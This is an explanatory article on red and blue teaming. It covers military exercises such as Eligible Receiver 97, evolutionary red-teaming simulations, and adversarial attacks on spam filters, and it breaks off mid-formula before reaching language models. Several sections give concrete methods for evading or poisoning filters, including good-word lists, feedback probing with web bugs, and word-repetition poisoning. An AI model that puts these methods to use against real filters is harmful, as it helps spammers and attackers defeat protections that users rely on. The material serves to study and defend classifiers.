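# Red teams and blue teams in machine learning: how searching for failures was used to improve classifiers, and how it passed to language models

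## The two roles and the terms they need

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. A blue team defends the system and fixes the failures the red team finds. Military planners used the pairing to test war plans, and computer security specialists later used it to test networks. In machine learning, the system is a model, and the red team searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. The blue team then changes the model, and the red team searches again.

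Much of this work has dealt with classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Researchers published the first attacks on spam filters in 2004 and turned to image classifiers about ten years later. Work on language models followed and led to disagreement over what "red teaming" now means.

### Where the names come from

In American war games during the Cold War, friendly forces were blue and enemy forces were red. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, credits the US military of that period with popularising teams that played the enemy to expose weaknesses before a real adversary did. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a panel of advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, describes red teaming as a relatively new term for an activity that goes back to studies and war games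 between the two world wars. The report applies the term to devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as to teams that play an enemy. It counts attacks on computer systems as enemy play, which is the sense that matters for machine learning.

Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise held from 9 to 13 June 1997, showed what such a team could do to computers. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes a red team from the National Security Agency that played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, and a blue team from several agencies that recommended defensive responses. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides, the red team only simulated its attacks on power grids and the 911 telephone system, basing them on vulnerabilities that analysts had assessed. It did break into defence computers, using commonly available hacking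 tools. A third phase added mock physical attacks, including a ship hijacking. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, later said that the blue team was on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it had.

The Joint Chiefs concluded that the Defense Department had little ability to detect or assess an attack on its networks and no structure for coordinating their defence. Eight months later, intruders broke into those networks through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The FBI traced them to two sixteen-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs recorded that the incident confirmed the findings of the exercise, which also meant that the gaps were still open. The red team had found them in June 1997, but the department did not set up its first joint command for network defence until December 1998.

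This account calls for some caution because much of it comes from the red team's own leaders, who campaigned for its release. The briefing slides that Martelle first obtained were heavily redacted, and the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) appeared more than twenty-three years after the event.

Military writers also examined why such exercises go wrong. Sandoz (2001), in *Red Teaming*, drew on his experience leading the red team in an experiment on finding and destroying mobile missiles. He argued above all that the red team must adapt. An opponent who changes methods after each defensive move forces the blue side to improve its plan or discard it, while one who follows a script merely confirms the plan. The Defense Science Board cited Millennium Challenge, a large experiment in 2002, as a case where the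 organisers controlled events so tightly that the enemy commander could not act freely.

Among the typical failures the board listed, a red team can grow too close to the organisation and lose its independence, or have too little contact with the blue side and become a sideline critic whose findings change nothing. A non-binding US doctrine note, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, makes independence from the planners and the intelligence staff a prerequisite. The board wanted both independence and close interaction between red and blue. It also listed two faults specific to teams that play an enemy. They can imagine an opponent who thinks as they do, or be too weak to give the blue side an interesting challenge. Both faults also occur in machine learning, where a weak attack can make a poor defence look sound.

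Machine learning developed a similar division of labour under other names. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. In those papers the two parties are an adversary and a classifier. The names "red team" for the adversary and "blue team" for the engineer who retrains the filter are applied in retrospect. The similarity between the roles does not show that the researchers took their method from the military. Military simulations in which programs evolved red agents are a separate case, because the sides in the simulated battle were already called red and blue.

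### Classifier, training set and loss

A spam filter takes an e-mail and returns "spam" or "not spam". An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a name, such as "cup" or "detergent". The spam filter works on numbers that represent the e-mail, called features. One simple scheme gives each word in a vocabulary a 1 if the message contains it and a 0 if it doesn't. A linear filter multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. Words like "lottery" end up with high weights, and words that occur mostly in office mail end up with low or negative ones.

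Nobody sets the weights by hand. An engineer gathers a training set, which is a collection of inputs with the right class attached to each, and runs a program that adjusts the weights until the classifier's answers fit. The measure of fit is the loss, a number that is small when the classifier's answer is right and grows as the answer gets worse. Write x₁ to xₙ for the training inputs, y₁ to yₙ for their right classes, and f for the classifier. The program then looks for the weights that make this total as small as it can:

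loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)

Training usually includes a penalty, called the regularisation term, that discourages weights which fit only chance patterns in the training set. To find out how the classifier does on new inputs, the engineer holds back a test set from the same source and measures the accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the classifier gets right.

Accuracy is an average over inputs that no opponent chose. A filter that gets 999 of 1,000 test messages right is excellent for ordinary mail, but a spammer needs only one wording that gets through, which he can then send a million times. The test estimates the mean loss over inputs that occur on their own, while the spammer looks for the maximum loss over all the inputs he can write. A low mean puts hardly any limit on that maximum. An adversarial example is an input deliberately built or altered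 to make a model get it wrong, and a classifier can have very many of them even if none appear in the test set.

Biggio and Roli illustrate the consequence with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on untouched data but loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so an engineer who compares only accuracy on untouched data will pick the one that is less robust to attack. Measurements on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, point to a related trade-off. The system had to recognise 28 objects. As a simple defence, one version rejected any image whose internal features lay too far from everything in the training set. This helped only against small alterations, and it caused some extra mistakes on images that nobody had attacked. Larger alterations made the features indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was aiming for, although to a person the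 picture still looked nothing like that object.

### The threat model

How well a classifier resists attack depends on the attacker. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Barreno and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along similar lines, and Biggio and Roli extended their taxonomy into a framework based on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

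The attacker's goal covers the kind of damage and how precise it has to be. A spammer who wants his message delivered attacks the integrity of the filter, which otherwise still works normally. Someone who makes the filter useless for its legitimate users attacks its availability, and someone who extracts information about the system, its users or its data attacks privacy. The attacker may care about certain inputs or any input, and may also need a particular error. An attacker who wants to cause confusion at a crossroads might only need a car's camera to misread a stop sign as anything else, but one who wants the car to drive on would rather have it read a speed limit.

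An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning method with its loss, and the trained weights. In a white-box attack, he knows all of these. In a black-box attack, he can only send inputs and read outputs. In a common intermediate case, which Biggio and Roli call gray-box, he knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the data nor the weights. He collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it, builds adversarial examples against the substitute, and tries them on the real target. In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, such examples also worked on the target with high probability, so keeping the weights secret protects a model less than it seems to.

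"Black-box" can also suggest that an attacker knows less than any real attacker does. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker at least knows what the classifier is for and must have some idea of which changes could affect it. In their example, a malware detector watches programs while they run, so hiding code that never executes in a malicious program changes nothing the detector measures.

Organisers of military red teams faced the same choice about access, and the Defense Science Board noted that they can vary how much a team knows. The Navy's long-running programme on the vulnerability of its missile submarines depended on access to the details of the target. The Missile Defense Agency, by contrast, had a team of British citizens who worked from unclassified American sources and foreign sources, with no direct contact with the American side. The outsiders' result is closer to what a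 foreign opponent could achieve. Full access lets the owner of a classifier approximate the worst case. Biggio and Roli describe white-box tests as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage. These bounds are only empirical because a stronger attack than the one tested may do more damage.

The remaining part, capability, is what the attacker can alter. An attacker who can alter the training data can corrupt the model before anyone uses it, which is called poisoning. If he can alter only the inputs to a finished model, the attack is called evasion. In either case, his task limits the changes he can make. Spam has to stay readable to sell anything, and a malicious program still has to do its harm after it is disguised.

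For images, researchers usually express the limit as a perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules of a test allow. Let x be the original picture and x′ the altered one. An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer then solves this problem:

maximise (highest score of any wrong class for x′) − (score of the right class for x′), subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ budget

When the difference is above zero, the classifier gives a wrong answer. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel, which tends to produce many faint changes, or a sum over the changes to all pixels, which tends to produce a few glaring ones. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure means little without the budget, so Biggio and Roli recommend raising the budget step by step and plotting how accuracy falls. They also warn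 against treating the smallest successful change as the most important one, a habit that comes from research on how unstable deep networks are. A spammer who can change ten words has no reason to stop at two if changing ten makes the filter more confident that his message is legitimate.

### Waiting for attacks or simulating them

A defender can learn about weaknesses from real attackers, which is called reactive defence. Spam filtering is an example. Filters learned to recognise the words of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the whole text inside a picture, where text filters could not read it. As the volume grew in 2006 and 2007, defenders compiled signatures of known spam images and used software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters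 that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and defenders trained classifiers on the visual properties of the images. Biggio and Roli report that image spam has since declined, but that spammers have kept inventing other tricks. Defenders learned of each new method only after spammers had used it on real mailboxes.

Proactive defence takes place before a system is released. The designer identifies plausible threats, simulates the corresponding attacks, devises countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process. Eligible Receiver was a simulation of this sort for computer networks. The intrusions of February 1998 illustrate the alternative, reactive defence, which responds to real attacks.

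A designer can simulate only attacks that somebody on the team has thought of. A team that had considered misspelled words but never pictures would have been as surprised in 2005 as everyone else. Even a team that tests in advance can therefore learn about new threat models from real attacks. Simulation is still useful because a failure does less harm when the red team finds it than when a spammer does, and because the designer can look at the model's weights, which most outsiders cannot.

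### The working loop

Biggio and Roli's proactive cycle has three steps: simulate attacks, devise countermeasures, and repeat. We can split these steps up and add a check on the failures and a rule for stopping, which gives a six-step loop that applies to both spam filters and language models.

1. Fix the threat model. The two sides write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before anyone attacks, so that neither can move the limits afterwards to suit the result.
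2. Search for failures. The red team looks for inputs that achieve the goal within those limits, by hand or with a program.
3. Verify them. Someone confirms that each input really is a failure. A disguised program that no longer runs is not malware that slipped through, and if people also take the altered picture for a cup, the classifier that answers "cup" has made no mistake.
4. Change the model. The blue team may retrain it on the inputs that the red team found, which is adversarial training, or it may choose other features or add a rule for rejecting suspicious inputs.
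5. Search again. The red team attacks the changed model afresh. Replaying the old inputs shows only whether the blue team has repaired those particular failures.
6. Decide when to stop. The owner needs a reason for ending the search, such as an agreed amount of effort that has turned up nothing new, and has to weigh what remains against the cost of another round.

The last two steps are the easiest to get wrong, because a search can fail either because the model is strong or because the attack is weak. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Against a nonlinear classifier, one that does more than add up weighted features, their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suggested that the nonlinearity made the classifier hard to evade, but admitted that they had no rigorous explanation. Biggio and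 Roli argue that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one. Biggio and other colleagues designed an attack that used the nonlinear classifier's mathematics to work out which features to change, and it evaded both classifiers of that kind and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

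## Evolving attackers against a simulated defence

Researchers began to use evolutionary algorithms to learn how to play the red and blue sides in military simulations. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, gives each one a score called its fitness, drops the weakest, and replaces them with altered copies or mixtures of the rest. The scores tend to rise over many rounds, called generations. The programmer has to supply a way of scoring candidates but doesn't need to know what a good one looks like.

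### Sorting networks and their parasites

The precedent for evolving both sides was Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, which set out to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the entries at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort any list of 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. Researchers had already reduced the count from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

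Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, and the better half produced the next generation. The best network he got this way needed 65 comparisons, a poor result that he attributed to two problems. The population settled on a decent design that almost any small change made worse. Also, after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the tests no longer separated good networks from bad ones.

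He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of those lists that the opposing network failed to sort. Once many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it scored well and multiplied, and the networks had to change. Runs with fixed scoring had tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites did not, even after tens of thousands. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, four fewer than before and one more than the record.

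Those figures are best results. Hillis wrote that parasites made the runs consistently better and faster, but he didn't report how much the results varied between runs. He also started every network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share. A network that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen numbers. Hillis could therefore prove that a network worked by testing it on those lists, whereas no such complete test exists for a battle plan or a spam filter.

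*Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* describes the scheme in general form. A candidate's fitness is proportional to the number of tests it passes, and a test's fitness is proportional to the number of candidates that fail it. Researchers later applied the scheme to several other problems, including neural-network classifiers.

### One hundred thousand runs against a fixed defence

In *Breaking Blue*, Upton, Johnson and McDonald (2004) evolved only the attacker. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government, and wanted to supplement manual red teaming, which takes a lot of experts' time. They modelled the defence of a fixed structure in an agent-based simulation, in which each attacker and defender is a separate agent that reacts to what it senses according to simple rules.

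Blue's parameters stayed the same throughout. They could stand for anything Blue controls, such as the number of guards, the arrangement of sensors or a security procedure. Each individual in the population was one complete setting of the Red agents' parameters. To score it, the program ran the simulation 50 times and took the mean. If r is the Red setting, b the fixed Blue setting and s the result of a single run, then

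fitness(r) = [s₁(r, b) + s₂(r, b) + … + s₅₀(r, b)] / 50

The algorithm compared individuals in small tournaments, kept the winners and randomly changed their parameters to produce new individuals. Each of the 25 generations had 80 individuals, and each individual was run 50 times, for a total of 100,000 runs.

Repeated runs are necessary because chance strongly affects the outcome of a simulated fight. *How Hard Is It To Red Team?* describes fitness in such systems as highly stochastic, since one configuration can lead to several outcomes. If Red succeeds in half of all runs, the share seen in 50 runs will typically be off by about seven percentage points. The search also picks the highest of 2,000 such means (80 individuals in each of 25 generations), so the winning score is probably partly due to luck, and a careful analyst runs the winning plan again before relying on it.

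Upton and colleagues did not publish the formula for the result of a run or how often Red got through. Their experiment shows that the method was practical in 2004, but not much about how well it worked. They did report that changing only parameter settings gave the search limited room to find different kinds of attack.

### The Singapore framework and its successors

DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation in Singapore, built a framework called Automated Red Teaming around the same combination of simulation and evolutionary search. In its urban-operations experiment, changing only behavioural parameters raised Red's survivability by 27%. Zeng, Decraene and colleagues (2011) report in *High-dimensional Objective-based Data Farming* that eight parameters were evolved, including squad aggressiveness and squad cohesion. The framework's developers hoped Blue's planners would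 use such results to refine their tactics.

A gain like this is hard to interpret without the starting rate. *Applying Automated Red Teaming in an Urban Ops Scenario* (Lee and Ang, 2006), a related study, used the framework in a scenario where a Blue company of tanks and other armoured vehicles had to clear a route through a built-up area. The search varied 21 Red parameters. Against a company with a balanced mix of vehicles, Red's average losses fell from 31.1 of its 44 units to 25.9, while Blue's rose from 8.8 of 17 vehicles to 11.1. Red therefore had 40% more survivors, but the share of its force that survived rose by only 12 percentage points.

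Lee and Ang concluded that Blue needed better sensors and ways to make Red's forces bunch together. They also suggested a show of force to reduce Red's aggression. In the simulation, the search sets aggression as a number, and the experiment did not test whether intimidation would lower it.

A coastal scenario from DSO gives a fuller picture of one attack and one response. In Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011), *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, three Blue boats patrol a coast and unarmed Red boats try to reach land. Red succeeds if at least one boat lands. For n Red boats, the score was

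fitness = (share of runs in which Red succeeds) × n² − (mean number of Red boats lost) + n

With five boats, the scoring formula gives Red 25 points for certain success and subtracts only one for each boat lost, which encourages sacrifices. The evolved plans with three or more boats did use some as decoys, while the two-boat plan went around the patrol. In 50 fresh runs, the two-boat plan succeeded 95% of the time. Speed probably helped, since every evolved Red plan used the maximum speed of 100, while Blue's boats patrolled at 60 and gave chase at 80. The formula had no penalty for speed.

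Ranjeet and colleagues then held that Red plan fixed and evolved Blue against it. The new Blue boats chased at 100, and the Red plan's success rate fell to 32%. The search had fitted the new Blue plan to this single opponent, however, and they warned that different Red tactics might defeat it.

By then, work of this kind was called computational red teaming. In *Computational Red Teaming*, Abbass and colleagues (2011) used the term for combining search techniques with multi-agent simulation to understand competition, and took examples from business and engineering as well as defence. Wheeler used it more broadly, for new analytic techniques that support red teaming, in *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming*, a report for Australia's defence science organisation.

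### Letting both sides evolve

Coevolution is a search that varies and selects attackers and defenders together and scores each against the other. Write F(r, b) for Red's average score when Red plays r and Blue plays b. Upton and colleagues looked for the r that makes F as large as possible against one fixed b. A defender would rather know which b leaves the strongest attacker with the lowest score:

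minimise over b [maximum over r of F(r, b)]

No program can try every r, so coevolution replaces the true maximum with the best score among its current attackers. Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) explain in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming* that a one-sided search finds weaknesses but leaves people to work out the repairs, while coevolution also searches for repairs and can produce plans that hold up against more kinds of attack. They also note that coevolution takes much more computation, and that a plan that copes with many attacks may do only moderately well against each.

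Testing defenders against only the current attackers can also lead to cycling, in which both sides keep adapting but neither improves. If Blue guards the northern approach, Red attacks from the south. Blue then moves south, Red switches to the north, and Blue moves back. A related failure is forgetting. When attackers stop using the southern route, defenders gain nothing from guarding it, and the population loses the ability to do so. Programmers can reduce this by keeping old opponents in an archive and testing new candidates against them.

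The contest can also become too unequal. If Red wins every fight, all Blue candidates get the same score, and there is no basis for selecting among them. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the parasites less virulent so that they don't always beat their hosts. Its results on sorting networks suggest that this can help.

McDonald and Upton (2005), in *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition*, tried coevolution on a US Marine Corps scenario, with four parameters for each side. Red and Blue took turns evolving for 30 generations against the other side's best performer, much as filter and spammer take turns in the work on spam from the same period. The best and worst scores changed little from turn to turn, so there was hardly any sign of the expected arms race. In five of six turns, Blue returned to almost the same preferences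 about keeping its distance from friendly units and approaching the enemy. McDonald and Upton suggested that the solutions may have been robust, or that the eight parameters may have had too little influence on the battle, but the experiment doesn't show which. They also noted that scoring against a mixture of good, poor and random opponents might have given more robust results than scoring against the best one.

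An analyst also needs to know which attack threatens which defence, and he can't learn that from a single winning plan. Hingston and Preuss (2011), in *Red teaming with coevolution*, designed an algorithm for this purpose that evolves strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies. They reported that it solved a difficult abstract problem well and gave useful insights on a practical red-team scenario. Its output is more useful to a planner than a score alone, because it pairs a good plan with the attack most likely to break it.

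Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, compared evolving one side with evolving both. They used a simulated computer network from a public competition in which only Blue learned, and extended it so that Red could learn too. Across four combinations of algorithm and agent design, scores peaked higher and stayed high longer when only one side evolved. When both evolved, the highs and lows were less extreme, and both sides' scores fluctuated.

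These scores do not show that one-sided training makes better agents. Blue can only lose points in this simulation, so its best possible score is 0, and some randomly generated Blue teams reached 0 immediately against the fixed Red team. A perfect score against such a weak opponent is little evidence of a good defence. Under coevolution, the best score can fall even though the program keeps its best team, because the opponents have improved. A fair comparison would test agents from both kinds of training against the same unfamiliar opponents. Hemberg and colleagues did not do this, and they list it as a limitation. Their populations were also small, with ten candidates a side, and each pairing met only twice.

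### What the simulator can express

An evolutionary search raises whatever score the program computes, even if that score reflects the modellers' mistakes. In a scenario where five Red vessels attack merchant ships at anchor, earlier experiments had suggested that Red did best on routes with three waypoints. Decraene and colleagues found that this result may have been an effect of the time limit, with the simulation stopping too early for Red to reach a fourth waypoint.

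Lee and Ang's results give reason for similar caution. They let the stealth of Red's ambush vehicles range from 0 to 99, because 100 would have made the vehicles invisible. The best Red forces had average stealth values of 97, 92 and 95 against the three types of Blue company. The search had pushed stealth almost to the limit the modellers set, and someone who knows the armoured vehicle would have to judge whether a real one could hide that well in a city.

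The choice of parameters also limits the search. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that experts usually select fewer than ten of the thousand or more parameters in a simulation, so the search may only confirm what they already assumed. When they evolved 60 parameters in the anchorage scenario, they found a Red plan in which the vessels avoided their own waypoints and were drawn to the central area. The plan destroyed half of the merchant ships without losing a vessel, and searches with fewer parameters had not produced a similar one. Its score can't show whether the plan would surprise a real defender or depends on an oddity in how the simulated ships move.

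A successful attack in such a simulation is therefore only a possible weakness until someone checks it against the real defence. A failed search is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the attacks that the program could represent and tried. Lee and Ang's simulation left out civilians, obstacles, faulty communications and infantry leaving their vehicles, so it could not reveal an attack that depended on any of them. Upton and colleagues saw their method as a first step, to be followed by more detailed simulations, war games and live drills. Researchers who attack a spam filter have one advantage, because they can run the search on the filter itself and don't need a model of it.

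## Attacking and retraining a spam filter

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks that he had presented at MIT in 2004. The target was POPFile, a free Bayesian spam filter that he had written. POPFile counts how often each word occurs in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail, and combines these frequencies into a probability that a new message is spam. Each user trains their own copy, so the word counts differ between mailboxes.

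In the simpler attack, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The other attack used feedback. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with different random words and a web bug. A web bug is a remote image that loads when someone opens the message, so the sender learns that it arrived. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in it. This gave him a short list of words that would get spam into his inbox. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), a discussion of the BBC's report on the test, mentions "Berkshire", "Marriott" and "wireless" as examples.

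Commenters on Slashdot objected that these words suited one man's mail, so a spammer would need a separate list for every recipient. They also pointed out that a filter that learned from the blocked copies would soon recognise the part of the message that never changed. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and noted that users can stop it by turning off remote images. The objection about separate lists is weaker where a whole company shares one filter, because the words found in a single search would work for every mailbox it protects.

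A spammer could also look for suitable words without sending thousands of messages. In *spam classification breaker*, an exchange on a programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his address online. About 40% of them were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail), but this method worked less well than the feedback attack. Another contributor had occasionally seen spammers reply to a person's public post and quote it in full, which fills the message with words that person uses.

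### Finding good words

Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared adding random dictionary words to spam with adding common English words. They took one short advertisement that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, recognised as spam, and generated 1,000 versions for each number of added words. CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes can also label a message "unsure". With 50 common words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions "unsure" and none legitimate, but with 100 it passed 943 as legitimate. Dictionary words were much less effective, and even adding 400 got only 858 versions through.

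When Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training data, 735 versions with 100 common words still passed the filter. All these figures come from one advertisement with very few header lines. Most filters use header lines as evidence, so the rates may not hold for ordinary spam.

A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used two linear filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter treats words as independent of one another within each class, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling errors.

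They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a list have an average weight of −0.01, the spammer needs about 100 of them.

A passive attacker chooses words without feedback from the filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since spammers had been adding such words for some time. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. The best passive method ranked words by how much more often they occurred in ordinary English texts than in a public collection of spam. With the most suitable texts, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, hence Lowd and Meek's figure of 150 words or fewer. But a real passive attacker could not tell which texts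 were most suitable. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words.

An active attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. He starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the legitimate one word by word towards the spam until the filter just barely blocks it. He then tests each dictionary word by adding it to this message, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version of the search also ranks the good words by testing which ones can outweigh a given spam word.

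| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but the active attacker needed far fewer words to get past it. The filter relied on some very large weights, and a single word with a large negative weight can cancel much of the evidence that a message is spam. Lowd and Meek trained another version with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacker then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

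### Retraining and its side effects

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can find or write ordinary paragraphs that contain the same words. The filter could also classify messages inconsistently, but the spammer can repeat his tests and average the results.

To test retraining as a defense, they added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages and retrained the filters with these messages included, a form of adversarial training. They duplicated the altered messages to give them extra weight. Before retraining, the attack with the best words had made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy over 99% less. On another 5,000 messages, both retrained filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, whether or not the spam contained the good words.

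That result covers only the word lists from the original search. Lowd and Meek did not report a second red-team attack, in which they would have searched for new good words against the retrained filters. They wrote that they assumed and hoped engineers could retrain a filter faster than spammers could find new words. They also chose the number of duplicates based on how well the filters did on test data, which may have made the result look slightly better than it was.

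Retraining can also do damage. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a spam message that POPFile blocked and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. POPFile rated the word as almost neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. But it counted every repetition as separate evidence, so the ratio of 1.15 was multiplied by itself 1,000 times to give a factor of about 10⁶², and the message passed as legitimate. In the mail of several long-time users, 50% to 80% of the most common English words also counted towards legitimate mail.

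When a user corrects the mistake, POPFile counts another 1,000 occurrences of "one" in spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected the filter after each one. POPFile then blocked a short, friendly e-mail that it had previously passed with near certainty. They had chosen the three words for that e-mail, but a spammer who sends hundreds of messages could find such words by chance. A simple fix is to limit how often the program counts a word in one message, or to have it ignore words that are nearly neutral.

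Other tests found the same side effect. Graham-Cumming recounts that Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming also tested a filter that retrained itself automatically on every message it classified. He fed it 341,700 extra spam messages, each containing only one random eight-letter word, to dilute the statistics for genuine spam words. This got only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through, so the attack worked but was hardly worth the effort.

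### How much a spammer has to learn

A list of good words serves for many messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many test messages a spammer needs to disguise one particular message as cheaply as possible. He knows the features and has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Write c(x) for the verdict, with 0 for legitimate, and a(x) for the cost of sending x instead of the message he would ideally like to send. His problem is then

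minimise a(x), subject to c(x) = 0

The spammer doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter to solve this problem. Lowd and Meek call it learnable if the number of queries he needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter's description. A less strict version accepts any solution whose cost is within a fixed multiple of the lowest.

For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, they proved that the spammer can get as close to the lowest cost as he likes. He finds each feature's weight by varying that feature alone until the filter's decision changes, then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

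Features that are either present or absent, like words, make the problem harder. Even deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst cases. An attacker can still find a good disguise if every change counts equally. The algorithm starts with the legitimate message and lists all the changes that would turn the ideal spam into it. It removes any change that isn't needed to get past the filter, and replaces two changes with one wherever possible. When it can do neither, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest one that works. If a list less than half as long also worked, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than two changes on the current list combined, and the algorithm would have made that exchange.

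In 1,000 runs with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. The median excess over the fewest changes possible was 14% against naive Bayes and 17% against maximum entropy, and no disguise exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. The search took a median of about 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of only 1,000 common words, those medians fell to about 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a pair of messages to start from, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

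The number of test messages worth sending depends on how much spam the spammer can then deliver. Lowd and Meek estimated that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The filters also stayed the same throughout each search, and Lowd and Meek left open how useful the spammer's knowledge would be against a frequently retrained filter.

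### The cheapest disguise

Retraining is a response to attacks spammers have already made. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues instead tried to calculate the spammer's best move in advance and build the filter around it. They described spam filtering as a game in which both players have utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is for them.

Let x be a message, y its true class, A(x) the message after the spammer has altered it, and C the filter's verdict. The spammer alters only spam. Write U for the filter owner's utility, V for the spammer's, and W for the cost of the spammer's changes. Each player wants the highest average over all messages:

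filter owner: average of U(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features

spammer: average of V(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

Measuring a feature may take substantial resources in fraud detection or counter-terrorism, but it takes almost none in spam filtering, so we can leave the measurement term out from here on.

The filter is naive Bayes. It computes the log-odds, the logarithm of how much more probable spam is than legitimate mail:

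L(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Each feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, adds its own term. Let p be the resulting probability that x is spam. Calling the message spam is the better choice for the owner if

p·U(spam, spam) + (1 − p)·U(spam, legit) > p·U(legit, spam) + (1 − p)·U(legit, legit)

where the verdict comes first in each bracket and the truth second. Rearranging gives a threshold for the odds:

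p / (1 − p) > T, where T = [U(legit, legit) − U(spam, legit)] / [U(spam, spam) − U(legit, spam)]

If a correct verdict is worth 1, letting a spam message through costs 1, and blocking a legitimate message costs 10, then T = (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. The filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. The gap is the amount by which the log-odds exceed this threshold:

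gap(x) = L(x) − log T

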